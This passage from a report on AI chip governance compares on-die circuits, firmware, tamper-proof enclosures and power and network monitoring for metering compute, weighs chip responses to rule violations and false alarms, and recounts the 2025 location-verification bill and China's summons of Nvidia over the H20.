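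The August 2024 memo rated the system's parts between 2 and 6 on a nine-level scale of technological readiness. It aimed for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025 and a rating of at least 7 for every part by the end of the effort. A team was already building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf components for less than $5,000 a unit, but did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. By April 2025 there was also a prototype that took detailed measurements of power use. Such measurements are useful evidence about a chip's activity, but a guarantee processor would need far more information to enforce complex rules. Dalrymple's February talk divided the question of feasibility into six smaller problems, some of which lacked complete solutions.

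Petrie and Aarne estimated that an outside research effort to produce a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million. The memo anticipated that funders would open calls for proposals. One call, *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, gives strong priority to decentralised or local checks to protect users' privacy. Ansari's April 2026 assessment suggests that no complete system existed by the end of 2025, the memo's target date.

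## 2025: Putting enforcement on the die, in firmware, in an enclosure or in the data centre

FlexHEG would add a processor beside the AI chip to measure and restrict its work. Circuits on the die, firmware that reads the chip's existing counters, or instruments elsewhere in the data centre could also do this. Metering is useful for comparing these options because researchers have proposed a way to do it with each one.

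Suppose a developer with 10,000 H100s declares a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. At 40% of their full speed, the chips would need about 29 days. A regulator wants to check the total and make sure the chips did not secretly train another model.

### What any meter needs

The regulator first has to decide what to count. O'Gara and colleagues list several candidates, including arithmetic operations, data sent to memory or to other chips, energy and clock cycles. Each is an imperfect measure. A counter for floating-point arithmetic, which handles fractions, would record nothing if the developer switched to integers. Clock cycles, the unit in Petrie's firmware licences, also include idle time. Counting several quantities makes cheating harder and lets the regulator rely on different ones as training methods change.

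Even a perfect count of a chip's arithmetic may not match the count used in the law. Baker and colleagues distinguish the operations a model requires from those the hardware performs. To save memory, chips often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. Recalculating all of them raises the arithmetic of training from about six operations per weight per token to about eight. The run truthfully declared as 10<sup>25</sup> operations would then appear on the meter as 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A law that sets a compute threshold therefore has to specify which operations count.

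Because users can reset the performance counters on current chips, O'Gara and colleagues want secure meters that reset only when permitted, such as when a licence is renewed. The total also has to survive a power cut. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is too slow to record every operation and wears out if the chip writes to it too often. If the chip saved its total once an hour, the owner could cut the power after 59 minutes and erase nearly an hour of work from the count. A capacitor could prevent this by supplying enough power to save the latest total as the chip shuts down. Another option is to round the total up at every restart, but this slightly overcounts honest owners' use whenever their power fails.

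The chip then signs the total. O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping the signing key in a small, separate cryptographic module, because a simple component is easier to check for flaws. The module would still sign a false total if someone altered the number on its way from the meter, so designers have to protect the connections as well as the components. Reports or licences tied to dates also need a clock that the owner cannot slow, for instance by changing the chip's temperature or power supply.

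### Thousands of small circuits on the die

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes spreading the meter over the whole die in thousands of "security blocks". Each block performs a small task that the chip cannot do without, such as addition or directing data left or right, and holds its own allowance, which starts at zero when the chip powers on. The allowance rises when the block receives a valid licence and falls by one with each operation the block performs. When it reaches zero, the block stops doing its task and the chip can no longer compute correctly.

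The licences work like the ones Petrie had proposed for chips without suitable memory. Each block generates a 128-bit random number, and the issuer signs a licence containing it, so an old licence cannot work again. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its wiring, which leaves no secret on the chip for an attacker to extract.

The signature check takes up most of the block. It needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the share of the chip is:

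10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.005, or 0.5%

This estimate treats every transistor as the same size and leaves out the wiring that carries the licences, but even double the estimate would be only 1% of the chip. The engineering work may be a bigger drawback. Petrie acknowledges that fitting thousands of blocks among the other circuits could complicate the chip's layout, and that a faulty block could stop a lawful customer's chip.

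If a chip had only one circuit to check licences, an attacker who disabled it could use the whole chip. With thousands of blocks, the attacker has to disable most of them without damaging the circuits beside them. Suppose an attacker can alter a block safely 99.9% of the time and has to alter all 10,000. The chance of finishing with a working chip is 0.999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about one in 22,000. Even with a 99.99% success rate per block, the attacker would ruin nearly two-thirds of the chips.

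This calculation does not apply to an attack that works on every block at once. A mistake in the shared design or theft of the issuer's private key could allow such an attack. The manufacturer could not replace the matching public key afterwards, because it is part of the wiring. Petrie therefore suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, requiring several parties to sign each licence, and mixing several block designs on the same chip.

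One of these designs uses no cryptography, in case someone learns to break the usual methods. The block and the issuer share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must include 50 that the block picks at random. After 100 monthly licences, an eavesdropper might know half the bits but would still have to guess about 25 of the next 50, which could take a year at one attempt a second.

Ansari objects that the blocks are spread across the chip without a sealed boundary to protect them. Petrie answers that the circuits on modern AI chips are too small for most ion-beam tools to edit accurately. Petrie mainly considers an attacker running a secret $1 billion project, without government backing, to unlock at least 10,000 chips. A state might have better tools or someone inside the factory. Ansari's survey cites an assessment that on-chip mechanisms had no functional prototypes, so the disagreement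 is still about unbuilt designs.

The design is a fairly crude meter. The issuer knows how much work it has allowed, but not how much the chip has done, because any unused allowance disappears when the power goes off. In the example, the licences would limit the developer's total work but would not show whether it was used for one model or several. Petrie suggests later versions could keep a signed log or permit only approved workloads.

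Owners of isolated data centres may also dislike sending out random numbers that could conceal stolen data. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes per renewal, but 10,000 blocks at 16 bytes each would need 160 kilobytes.

Only the chip's designer can add the blocks, and only to new chips. A foreign government relying on the blocks would also have to trust the factory. Petrie proposes that inspectors take apart a random sample of finished chips and compare them with the design. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed such countermeasures and concluded that no single technique protects sufficiently against tampering during design and manufacture. They recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the most critical chips.

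### Firmware that reads the existing counters

The cheapest meter would use the performance counters already on chips. Firmware would read them every few seconds, add the results to a protected total and sign it. The manufacturer would have to write and sign the firmware, and owners would have to install it, but nobody would have to replace a chip. If firmware licensing is a fair comparison, the update might take months rather than years.

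Firmware can also use the counters to identify the kind of work a chip is doing. Ansari describes a classifier that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using measurements such as power, network traffic and how busy the chips were. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) summarises a later test by Rahman and Tajdari, which reached 98% on nine types of chip. Detection fell to 43% for one form of disguised training, and a developer with something to hide would choose the disguise that worked best.

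*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports an error of about 5% in either direction for the power readings built into Nvidia's chips. If all 10,000 chips in the example read 5% low, the total would leave out the power used by 500 chips. Random errors would mostly cancel out over so many chips, so a shared bias matters more.

Tampering is a more serious problem than measurement error, because someone who takes control of the firmware can report any number. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips could resist this. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD technologies for protecting firmware and confidential data. Rohlf warned that attackers could exploit a single firmware flaw on thousands of chips.

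These weaknesses matter less when a cloud company owns the chips and rents them to the developer. The company already records chip-hours for billing and has little reason to falsify the counters for a customer. If the developer owns the data centre, as in the example, the regulator has no such independent record.

### A guarantee processor in an enclosure

The guarantee processor in flexHEG can check the AI chip's own count, because it handles the data going in and out and can repeat some of the calculations. Petrie and colleagues propose combining the records of many devices into a single signed statement, for instance that a model took fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, without revealing the exact figure. This would answer the regulator's question more directly than any of the other meters would.

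Petrie and colleagues would also allow several AI chips to share an enclosure and a guarantee processor. With eight chips in each, the developer would need 1,250 enclosures instead of 10,000. However, an attacker who opened one enclosure could free all eight chips from the processor's control. Ansari considers a single processor easier to protect than scattered blocks, but points out that it is also a single point of failure. Ansari found no published answer to how much the chips would slow down if all their data had to pass through the processor. The designers could start from OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open-source designs for roots of trust.

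The enclosure is probably the harder part to build. An AI chip uses hundreds of watts, so the enclosure has to let heat escape while still blocking tools. O'Gara and colleagues describe a mesh of fine wires that detects cuts, and a radio system that detects changes in how waves reflect inside the box. Both need electricity, so the enclosure would need a battery to keep them running during shipping and storage.

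Another version measures tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure and uses them to calculate the device's secret key. Drilling a hole changes the measurements, so the device can no longer calculate the right key when it starts. This protects the key even while the power is off. Much of the earlier research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and other small, low-power devices, so engineers would have to adapt it considerably for AI chips.

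A sealed enclosure also makes repairs harder. At the rate Meta recorded while training Llama 3.1, 10,000 chips would have nearly five unexpected interruptions a day. Technicians can fix some of these without touching the hardware, but would have to open or replace an enclosure to fix others.

Manufacturers could add only a limited version of the guarantee processor to existing chips. Baker and colleagues explain that the H100's memory sits in the same package as the die, and that the links between chips are proprietary and carry terabytes of data a second. Inserting a device into either connection would therefore be very difficult. The processor would more realistically sit at the edge of the server, where traffic is slower, but there it could not check what the eight chips inside exchanged with each other.

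### Measuring electricity and network traffic

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. One relies on security features in the chips, and three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The other two use devices outside the chip. One uses sensors that measure physical quantities such as power, and the other uses taps that copy network traffic. The regulator can choose a simple design and a trusted supplier for these devices, and does not have to rely on anything the AI chip reports.

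A power meter can show how long a server was busy, but not how many operations it performed. The regulator could compare the total chip-hours with what the declared run should have needed. Suppose the regulator assumes that the developer used 50% of the chips' full speed. The run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations should then have taken 5.6 million chip-hours. If the developer achieved only 40%, the meters would show 7.0 million, and an honest developer would have to explain the extra 1.4 million.

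Assuming too low a speed leaves room for cheating. If the regulator assumed 40% and the developer secretly reached 50%, the same 6.9 million chip-hours would cover the declared run and another 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about eight times the computation used to train GPT-3. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on the best speed achieved for similar work, and helping honest developers to reach it.

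The regulator could instead estimate the number of operations directly from the energy used. This is difficult because the energy per operation depends on the kind of arithmetic, the temperature, the cooling and the wear on the chip. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking whether the pattern of power use over time matches the declared work.

Kimpson tested this last idea on a single H200 by clamping a current probe to its power cable. The declared work was answering prompts and sitting idle. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to recordings of that work, so the monitor needed no examples of cheating. Kimpson then hid 188 bouts of training among the prompts, and the monitor detected all of them, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

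At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, although a single alarm is too few to estimate the rate well. A regulator could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would set off many probes together. The AI model in the test was also tiny, with 168 million weights, and Kimpson did not test whether an owner could fool this detector by adjusting the disguise.

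The method depends on an honest recording of the declared work, which the regulator has to make on the owner's chips. Kimpson mixed 90 seconds of training, in 18 five-second samples, into the 340 samples that set the alarm level. The monitor then missed every sample of one kind of hidden run, in which training shared the chip with declared work. False alarms did not increase, so the regulator would have had no warning. Testing with undisguised training would not have exposed the problem either, because the monitor still detected more than 99% of it.

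Probes on every chip would also mean opening thousands of servers. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tried to detect training from the power supply of an entire data centre. In ordinary training, the chips alternate about once a second between computing, which uses a lot of power, and exchanging results, which uses less. In simulations, a program that followed this rhythm detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter had to take only two readings a second.

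A developer could obscure the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each step. The most extreme variation hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute observations, but a day of monitoring still detected at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale training, this variation also increased the computation needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%, so a developer with a fixed number of chips might have to train for roughly two to four times as long.

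By April 2026, Ansari had found no published figures for how often power monitoring mistakes other work for training. The simulations give a first estimate of how often it mistakes inference for training. But other work with a regular cycle could also trigger the detector, and Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre with many chips. The rhythm also shows only that training is happening, so the regulator would still need the chip-hour calculation to estimate its size.

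Network taps could in principle reveal more, because they copy the data itself. A tap between servers might have to handle 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would save only random samples. The owner would also have to share the keys to any encrypted traffic, at least with a computer that both sides trusted. Baker and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to use such samples to show that a cluster ran only the declared program.

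Owners cannot improve the result by breaking into the AI chip, but they can try to bypass the instruments. Baker and colleagues want inspectors to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators, and to compare the electricity readings with the heat leaving the building. Owners, in turn, worry that a sensor could contain spying equipment. They could take apart a random sample, and inspectors could read the rest on site instead of connecting them to the internet.

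### Combining the places

The table applies to metering, and some of its entries would change for other tasks. A power meter, for example, could not check a chip's identity.

| Place | What it can measure | Who must cooperate | Time to deploy | Existing chips? | What the owner's physical access does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits on the die | The amount of work the issuer has allowed | Chip designer, factory and licence issuer | Years to design, then years to replace older chips | No | The owner must alter thousands of circuits on each chip, unless they share a flaw |
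| Firmware and existing counters | Operations, data movement and power | Manufacturer and owner | Possibly months | Many | The owner may be able to falsify every reading |
| Guarantee processor in an enclosure | Data entering and leaving, with some calculations repeated | Chip and server manufacturers | One to four years for new designs, plus time to replace older chips | A limited version | Reliability depends on the enclosure, which a state can probably open |
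| Power meters | Active hours, energy and patterns of use | Owner and inspectors | Site meters already exist; sensors on each chip would take longer | Yes | The owner may bypass the meter or corrupt the reference recording |
| Network taps | Samples of traffic between servers | Owner and probably network suppliers | Unknown, because the analysis needs more research | Yes, between servers | The owner may use hidden connections |

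Power meters have the large practical advantage of working with chips that lack good security. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They expect external devices to be most useful while a regulator can tolerate some undeclared computing. As better training methods reduce the computation needed for a dangerous model, the regulator will need smaller margins of error, which secure circuits in the chip might eventually provide.

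Using two meters also makes false reporting harder. If the developer in the example froze the chips' counters to hide 1.4 million chip-hours, the electricity meter would still record the energy used. A hidden power cable would bypass that meter, but the counters would keep running. The developer would have to get around both and make their results agree. Tampering with thousands of chips would probably also involve many employees, any of whom might report it.

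*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) also combines several methods. According to IAPS, Harack and colleagues made pessimistic assumptions about the technology and politics to see which conclusions would still hold. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that four, including the one by Baker and colleagues and the one by Harack and colleagues, use on-chip verification. All four also include off-chip verification, inspectors and tamper-proof cameras.

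Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a combination to be enough for known facilities, partly because inspectors can cut the power if they are still unsure what the chips are doing. They do not expect it to solve the problem of undeclared data centres, which becomes harder as the number of chips needed for a violation falls.

Several layers that depend on the same information give less protection than their number suggests. For example, a regulator might use the chip's own firmware to confirm that it was running only declared work while a probe recorded the power pattern. If the owner controlled the firmware, the chip could train a model during the recording and corrupt both checks. Baker and colleagues would instead record the pattern on the regulator's own hardware. This prevents the attack but works only if two chips doing the same work produce similar enough patterns.

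## 2024 to 2026: What a chip does when a rule is broken

A meter can show that a developer has passed a limit, but designers also have to decide how the chip responds. Proposed responses range from storing a record to igniting a layer of incendiary material on the die.

### From a stored record to a ruined chip

| Response | Where it appears | What the owner loses | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
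| Record the event | Shavit's snapshots | Nothing until an inspector comes | Nothing to undo |
| Report it | Location checks | Time spent answering questions | Explain the result |
| Refuse to renew a licence | Petrie's firmware licences | Nothing until the current licence runs out | Issue a new licence |
| Reduce speed | RAND's offline licensing | Up to 99% of the chip's performance | Issue a new licence |
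| Cut fast networking | FlexHEG's baseline rules | The ability to train large models | Install the current rules |
| Halt | Petrie's firmware licences and the later off-switch circuits | All use of the chip for a time | Issue a new licence |
| Erase keys | Sealed enclosures | The chip, and any data that only those keys unlock | Load new keys, if the manufacturer can |
| Disable permanently | FlexHEG's fuses | The chip | Buy another |

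The order is approximate. A company that uses single servers to answer customers' questions might barely notice the loss of fast networking between servers, but it could not stay in business if its chips ran at 1% of their normal speed.

The mildest responses leave the chip running. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, stresses that the software for these checks could not slow or disable a chip, even one that had been moved to another country. It contrasts this with a kill switch, which both China and Nvidia have objected to. Even so, CNAS expects location checks to reveal which companies and countries resell chips to China, and the US government could then target them with new controls or sanctions.

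Petrie gives the example of a regulator that stops issuing licences for chips an inspector has found to be missing. Regulators could also delay licences more generally if someone discovered very dangerous abilities in a new model, even though many of the affected owners would have broken no rule. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls this a "pause button". *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (Knight, 2024) reported that CNAS's Tim Fist also suggested allowing developers to deploy a model only if it had scored above some threshold in a safety evaluation.

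The effect of refusing an owner a licence depends on how the chip behaves without one. RAND proposed limiting an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance. At that level, an H100 could still perform about 10 trillion operations a second, probably enough to save unfinished work, but 10,000 of them would do no more than 100 normal ones. O'Gara and colleagues note that a chip could instead restrict only one function, such as transfers to memory. In July 2026, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposed circuits that could slow a chip by varying amounts while it runs.

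Cutting fast networking doesn't affect small users. In the 2024 flexHEG report, Petrie and colleagues suggest a baseline for chips without the latest rules. It limits only the size of a cluster, so small jobs could still run at full speed.

In the same report's design, if a program exceeds a limit, the guarantee processor blocks the chip's communications or restricts its power, and the chip can return to work once the program complies. But if sensors detect someone cutting into the enclosure, the device destroys itself. A temporary halt would give little protection because an attacker who had opened the enclosure could spend months removing the lock.

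Some commercial security modules already erase their keys when they detect tampering. For an AI chip, O'Gara and colleagues suggest deleting the key it needs to start. The FlexHEG design goes further, with thousands or millions of one-time memory elements spread across the chip. Once the device set them, nearby circuits, such as those that multiply numbers, would stop working. Capacitors beside the elements would store enough energy to set them even if an attacker had cut the power. Petrie and colleagues favour antifuses, which form a permanent electrical connection when set, but they want more research on whether an automated ion beam could quickly repair the damage.

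Other methods would physically damage the silicon. A capacitor could ignite a thin layer of nanothermite, a mixture of tiny reactive particles, on the surface of the die. Manufacturers could add the nanothermite during packaging without redesigning the chip, but Petrie and colleagues warn that it might complicate production and create a safety hazard. O'Gara and colleagues also mention acid and a material that expands when heated until the chip shatters.

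### Commands, lapsing permissions and automatic responses

The terms "kill switch" and "off-switch" can refer to three arrangements that give power to different people.

In a remote shutdown, whoever holds the signing key sends the chip a signed command to stop. The keyholder can do this at any moment, and a thief with the key could stop all the chips. Petrie rejects this approach because the command cannot reach a disconnected chip.

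With a lapsing permission, a chip stops working when its licence expires unless a new one arrives. Petrie's "off-switches" work this way, despite their name, and so does most of what Ansari classes as remote disablement. The issuer cannot stop a chip in the middle of a 90-day licence, but it can eventually stop every chip by not renewing licences. A government could therefore cut off a foreign customer without issuing an order that the customer could challenge.

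Dividing the signing power between governments raises the same problem for licences as for rules that expire. If a licence needs *k* signatures from *n* governments, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals block it. With five governments, one refusal stops the chips if all five must sign, and it takes three refusals if three signatures are enough. If one signature is enough, all five must refuse, so any one government could keep a violator's chips running.

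An automatic response needs no message from outside. The people who designed the sensors and wrote the rules decided in advance when it would happen. Nobody can cancel a destructive response, but an automatic response need not be destructive. O'Gara and colleagues describe a chip that would determine its location and restrict itself in a prohibited country. Ansari cites a proposal in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* for tamper-proof caps that halt a chip after a fixed number of operations.

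### When the network or the licensing server fails

Cutting the network has no direct effect on an automatic response, but it prevents a shutdown command from reaching a smuggled chip. Chips that depend on a lapsing permission keep running until their licences are used up. If owners renewed 30-day licences with ten days left, no chip would stop during the first ten days of an outage. A smuggler would get the same ten days, plus whatever remained of the licence when the theft was discovered.

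Petrie suggests that licences last long enough, for instance several days, for engineers to restore communication or find another route, such as a satellite link or a storage device sent by courier. For data centres that stay offline for security, Petrie and colleagues propose a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction, so that licences could come in without any risk of confidential data leaving by the same route. A data diode would suit licences with serial numbers, but the off-switch circuits must first send out a random number for the issuer to sign, so they would need a separate outgoing route.

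If the licensing server fails, the effect is the same as cutting every customer's network connection at once. Petrie acknowledges that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys, all the chips would stop for good. The issuer should therefore keep encrypted backups in several places, although each additional copy gives a thief another target. A faulty firmware update could also stop chips that are being used lawfully, and Petrie and colleagues call for more work on how to recover from one without weakening security.

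Automatic responses have a different weak point, their power supply. In the flexHEG design, the device disables itself if external power and the enclosure's battery both fail, so that an attacker can't just wait for the battery to run down. This means a lawful owner could lose a shipment of chips that sat too long in a warehouse. A saboteur might also try to set off the sensors in a competitor's data centre, so the designers require that nobody be able to trigger the response on a large scale.

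### A hundred false alarms a week

Suppose a regulator checks a million chips every week, and the check wrongly fails one in every 10,000 lawful chips. The regulator would flag 100 lawful chips a week, or 5,200 a year. The table is based on the assumptions that an inquiry takes four hours of staff time, that a slowed chip returns to full speed after three days, and that a new chip costs $30,000.

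| Response | 100 errors in a week, scattered over many sites | 5,200 errors at one site, all at once |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | 400 hours of staff time | Perhaps one long inquiry |
| Cut to 1% speed | 7,100 chip-hours of lost work, or far more in large training runs | 370,000 chip-hours, and probably every large training run at the site |
| Permanent loss | $3 million of chips | $156 million of chips |

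The cut to 1% can be expensive because, in ordinary training, all the chips wait for the slowest one after each step. One slowed chip could leave a cluster the size of Meta's, with 16,384 chips, almost idle. If the operators took an hour to find and replace it, they would lose about 16,000 chip-hours. If all million chips worked in such clusters, 100 errors a week would waste about 1.6 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that is about $4.9 million a week, more than the price of 100 new chips. A chip that stopped completely would be easier to find, so a halt might do less damage here than a severe slowdown.

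In practice, errors would probably come in groups. One damaged cable can delay the replies of every chip in a data centre, and a cooling failure might set off the temperature sensors in many enclosures. This makes inquiries easier, since one explanation can cover thousands of chips, but makes the other responses more dangerous.

An alarm is also more likely to be correct when more chips are being smuggled. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 and 2025 works out to about 4,500 smuggled chips a week. If the check flagged that many, along with the 100 lawful chips, 98% of the alarms would be correct. But if the mechanism deterred most smugglers and only 50 chips a week were smuggled, two-thirds of the alarms would be false. A response that seemed reasonable when the system was new could therefore become much too harsh once smuggling had fallen.

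Tamper sensors need a far lower error rate than weekly location checks, because they run constantly and a false alarm can permanently disable a chip. Petrie and colleagues make a tolerable rate of false alarms one of their design goals but do not give a figure. They also suggest using many sensors, each able to trigger the response alone, so that an attacker cannot defeat the system by disabling one of them. Every added sensor means more false alarms. If each enclosure had ten sensors and no more than one chip in 1,000 could be lost each year, each sensor could raise a false alarm only about once in 10,000 years. Requiring two sensors to agree would reduce false alarms, but an attacker would then have to disable only nine sensors instead of all ten.

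### Time for the owner to answer

The simplest way to strengthen the evidence is to repeat the check. If errors were independent, a lawful chip would have a one in 100 million chance of failing two weekly checks in a row. Among a million chips, that would happen about once every two years. However, a chip that fails because of a bad connection will probably fail again the following week. The second check should therefore use another method, such as sending someone to the data centre to read the serial number.

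Allowing time for a visit also gives a violator time to use the chips. A grace period of a week would let 10,000 smuggled H100s complete about a quarter of a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a month would let them finish it. At 1% speed, they would complete only about 1% of the run in a month. The regulator could give the owner a week at full speed to explain, then reduce the chips to 1% while an appeal continued. A smaller reduction would still involve a trade-off, since half speed would halve the work of honest owners and smugglers alike.

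A one-week grace period seems reasonable for avoiding mistakes when the suspected violation is the resale of a few hundred chips. It is harder to justify if the chips might be completing a model that governments have agreed to prohibit. A rapid halt could then be worth the disruption, as long as the regulator could reverse it. Each chip's total grace period also has to be limited, or a smuggler could claim a new one after every failed check.

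Designers have said little about who would hear an appeal. Petrie leaves the decision to authorize a chip outside the scope of the off-switch design, and O'Gara and colleagues consider issuing licences mainly a question of policy. A fair procedure would at least need to tell the owner why the chip failed, let someone other than the issuer review the evidence, and set a deadline for the decision. If chips stayed slow until the reviewer decided, an understaffed office could punish lawful owners for months, but automatically restoring full speed at the deadline would give violators a reason to flood the office with appeals.

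A chip whose fuses have blown cannot be restored, so an owner who wins an appeal could get at most a replacement. The manufacturer could not offer replacements freely, because attackers would then get a new chip after each failed attempt to break into one. Someone would first have to examine the remains of the old chip for signs of tampering. Nanothermite would make this harder, because the heat that stops attackers from studying the chip could also destroy evidence that the owner did nothing wrong.

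## 2025: Governments and Nvidia take up location verification

In 2025, American lawmakers and officials took up one of the milder designs, a location check that leaves the chip running whatever the result. Nvidia argued publicly against built-in controls that summer, but by December it had privately demonstrated its own location check.

### The Chip Security Act as introduced

Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported on May 5 that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who trained as a physicist, was planning a bill to verify the location of AI chips after their sale. Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced a Senate bill three days later. Foster and Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a House version the same month.

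Cotton's *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. The requirement would have applied before anyone exported a chip, re-exported it or transferred it to a new user within a foreign country. A chip already abroad would have needed the check only if its owner wanted to resell it lawfully, so the bill would not have reached chips already smuggled into China.

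The bill allowed location verification by software, firmware, hardware or a physical device, as long as the technique was "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law. That wording favoured methods that existing chips could support, such as timing a chip's signed replies to trusted servers.

Export licence holders would also have had to report to the Bureau of Industry and Security any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been the target of tampering. The department could have kept a record of every covered chip's location and current user, much like the directory in Shavit's scheme. The bill set no automatic consequence for a chip that failed a check, and it did not specify whether a disconnected chip's failure to respond would count as credible information.

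The Commerce and Defense Departments would have had a year to study more ambitious mechanisms: tamper resistance, ways to verify a chip's workload, and ways to change how an illegally acquired chip functions. They would have had to estimate each method's effect on performance, the risk of new vulnerabilities, and the cost of defeating it at scale. If the Commerce Department had then chosen to require any of these mechanisms, it would have had up to two more years to do so.

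The bill was less careful about location checks, requiring no similar study of their costs or vulnerabilities before they became mandatory. Its instruction to prioritize confidentiality covered only the later mechanisms. The 180-day deadline made this worse, since the department would have had to choose a method, write the rule and give manufacturers time to comply. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement text dated July 15, extended the deadline to a year and required chips to be "secured by" a mechanism instead of "outfitted with" one. The new wording probably left more room for checks that run partly outside the chip. The bill had not moved through Congress by August, and its main progress came in 2026.

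### Why location came before licences and meters

Location checks could help enforce existing export law. An application for a US export licence states where a chip is going and who will use it, so finding the chip in another country is evidence of a possible violation. Metering could not help enforce a comparable US rule, because in January 2025 President Trump had revoked the executive order that required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Before limiting workloads, the government would have had to decide which kinds to prohibit.

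Location checks also require less of the chip than metering or licensing, which would have needed better-protected hardware. The chip only has to keep a key secret and sign a reply, and Nvidia's H100 could already sign statements about itself.

Licences could also have served the export controls, but foreign customers would have needed continuing permission to use their own data centres. A location check only produces evidence, so it was easier to present as good for exports. Senator Tom Cotton said in his office's announcement, *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries*, that the security measures would let the United States keep expanding access to its technology.

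The bill's opening section likewise anticipated more flexible controls and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. But the bill would not have required the Commerce Department to loosen controls, only to include any recommendations for doing so in its annual reports to Congress. In 2024, CNAS had proposed binding promises of market access, which would have given chip companies a much stronger reason to cooperate.

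### The Action Plan and the dispute over the H20

The Trump administration endorsed the idea in July, when the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* recommended that the Commerce Department, the White House science office and the National Security Council work with industry to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" on advanced AI chips to ensure that the chips were not in "countries of concern". The recommendation had no deadline and did not commit the government to a mandate. The plan also recommended working with intelligence officials to find new diversion routes, and sending more inspectors to high-risk countries where the Bureau of Industry and Security had no export control officer.

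Interconnect's *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan* welcomed the extra clarity about smuggling but noted that a company could lawfully install a large cluster of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Malaysia and rent it to customers the US government would object to. Every chip would still pass its location check. This is a fair objection to relying on location alone, and the government did not address it until the export rule of November 2026, which covers some data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

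The American proposals soon caused trouble for Nvidia in China, where it had just received permission to resume sales of the H20. On July 21, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain backdoors that let manufacturers control them remotely. Ten days later, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain the H20's alleged "backdoor safety risks" and submit supporting documents. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*).

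Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement, which gave two reasons for concern. American lawmakers had called for tracking features on exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Published research gave more support to the claim about location than to the claim about remote shutdown. RAND had found that the H100 could prove its identity but had found no logic on the chip that would enforce a licence. Nvidia could perhaps have written firmware to restrict its chips, but that would not mean chips already on sale contained a hidden switch.

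The H20 was also an odd chip to have these fears about. Nvidia had designed it to stay below the performance limits in the earlier export rules, so Cotton's bill, which covered only products in the controlled categories and their successors, might not have applied to it. Even if it had, a location report from a chip sold lawfully to a customer in Shanghai would not have revealed a violation. Chinese officials had more reason to worry about the bill's later stage, in which the US government would study ways to change how chips function.

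A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs put the maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. The larger danger was a formal cybersecurity review. In 2023, the American memory maker Micron failed such a review less than two months after it began. Some operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying its products, and private companies grew cautious too.

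By August 12, Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging a range of firms from using the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Location proposals were probably not the only cause. Geopolitechs had already noticed growing scepticism about the H20 after American officials called it outdated and suggested that selling it would slow the growth of Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor.

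### Nvidia's statement and the administration's plans

In early August, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published a longer response titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It argues that any built-in control that can disable a chip creates a single point of failure, which hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit. Reber's main precedent is the Clipper chip of 1993. Researchers found flaws that could let outsiders tamper with it, and the government's backdoor made users distrust it.

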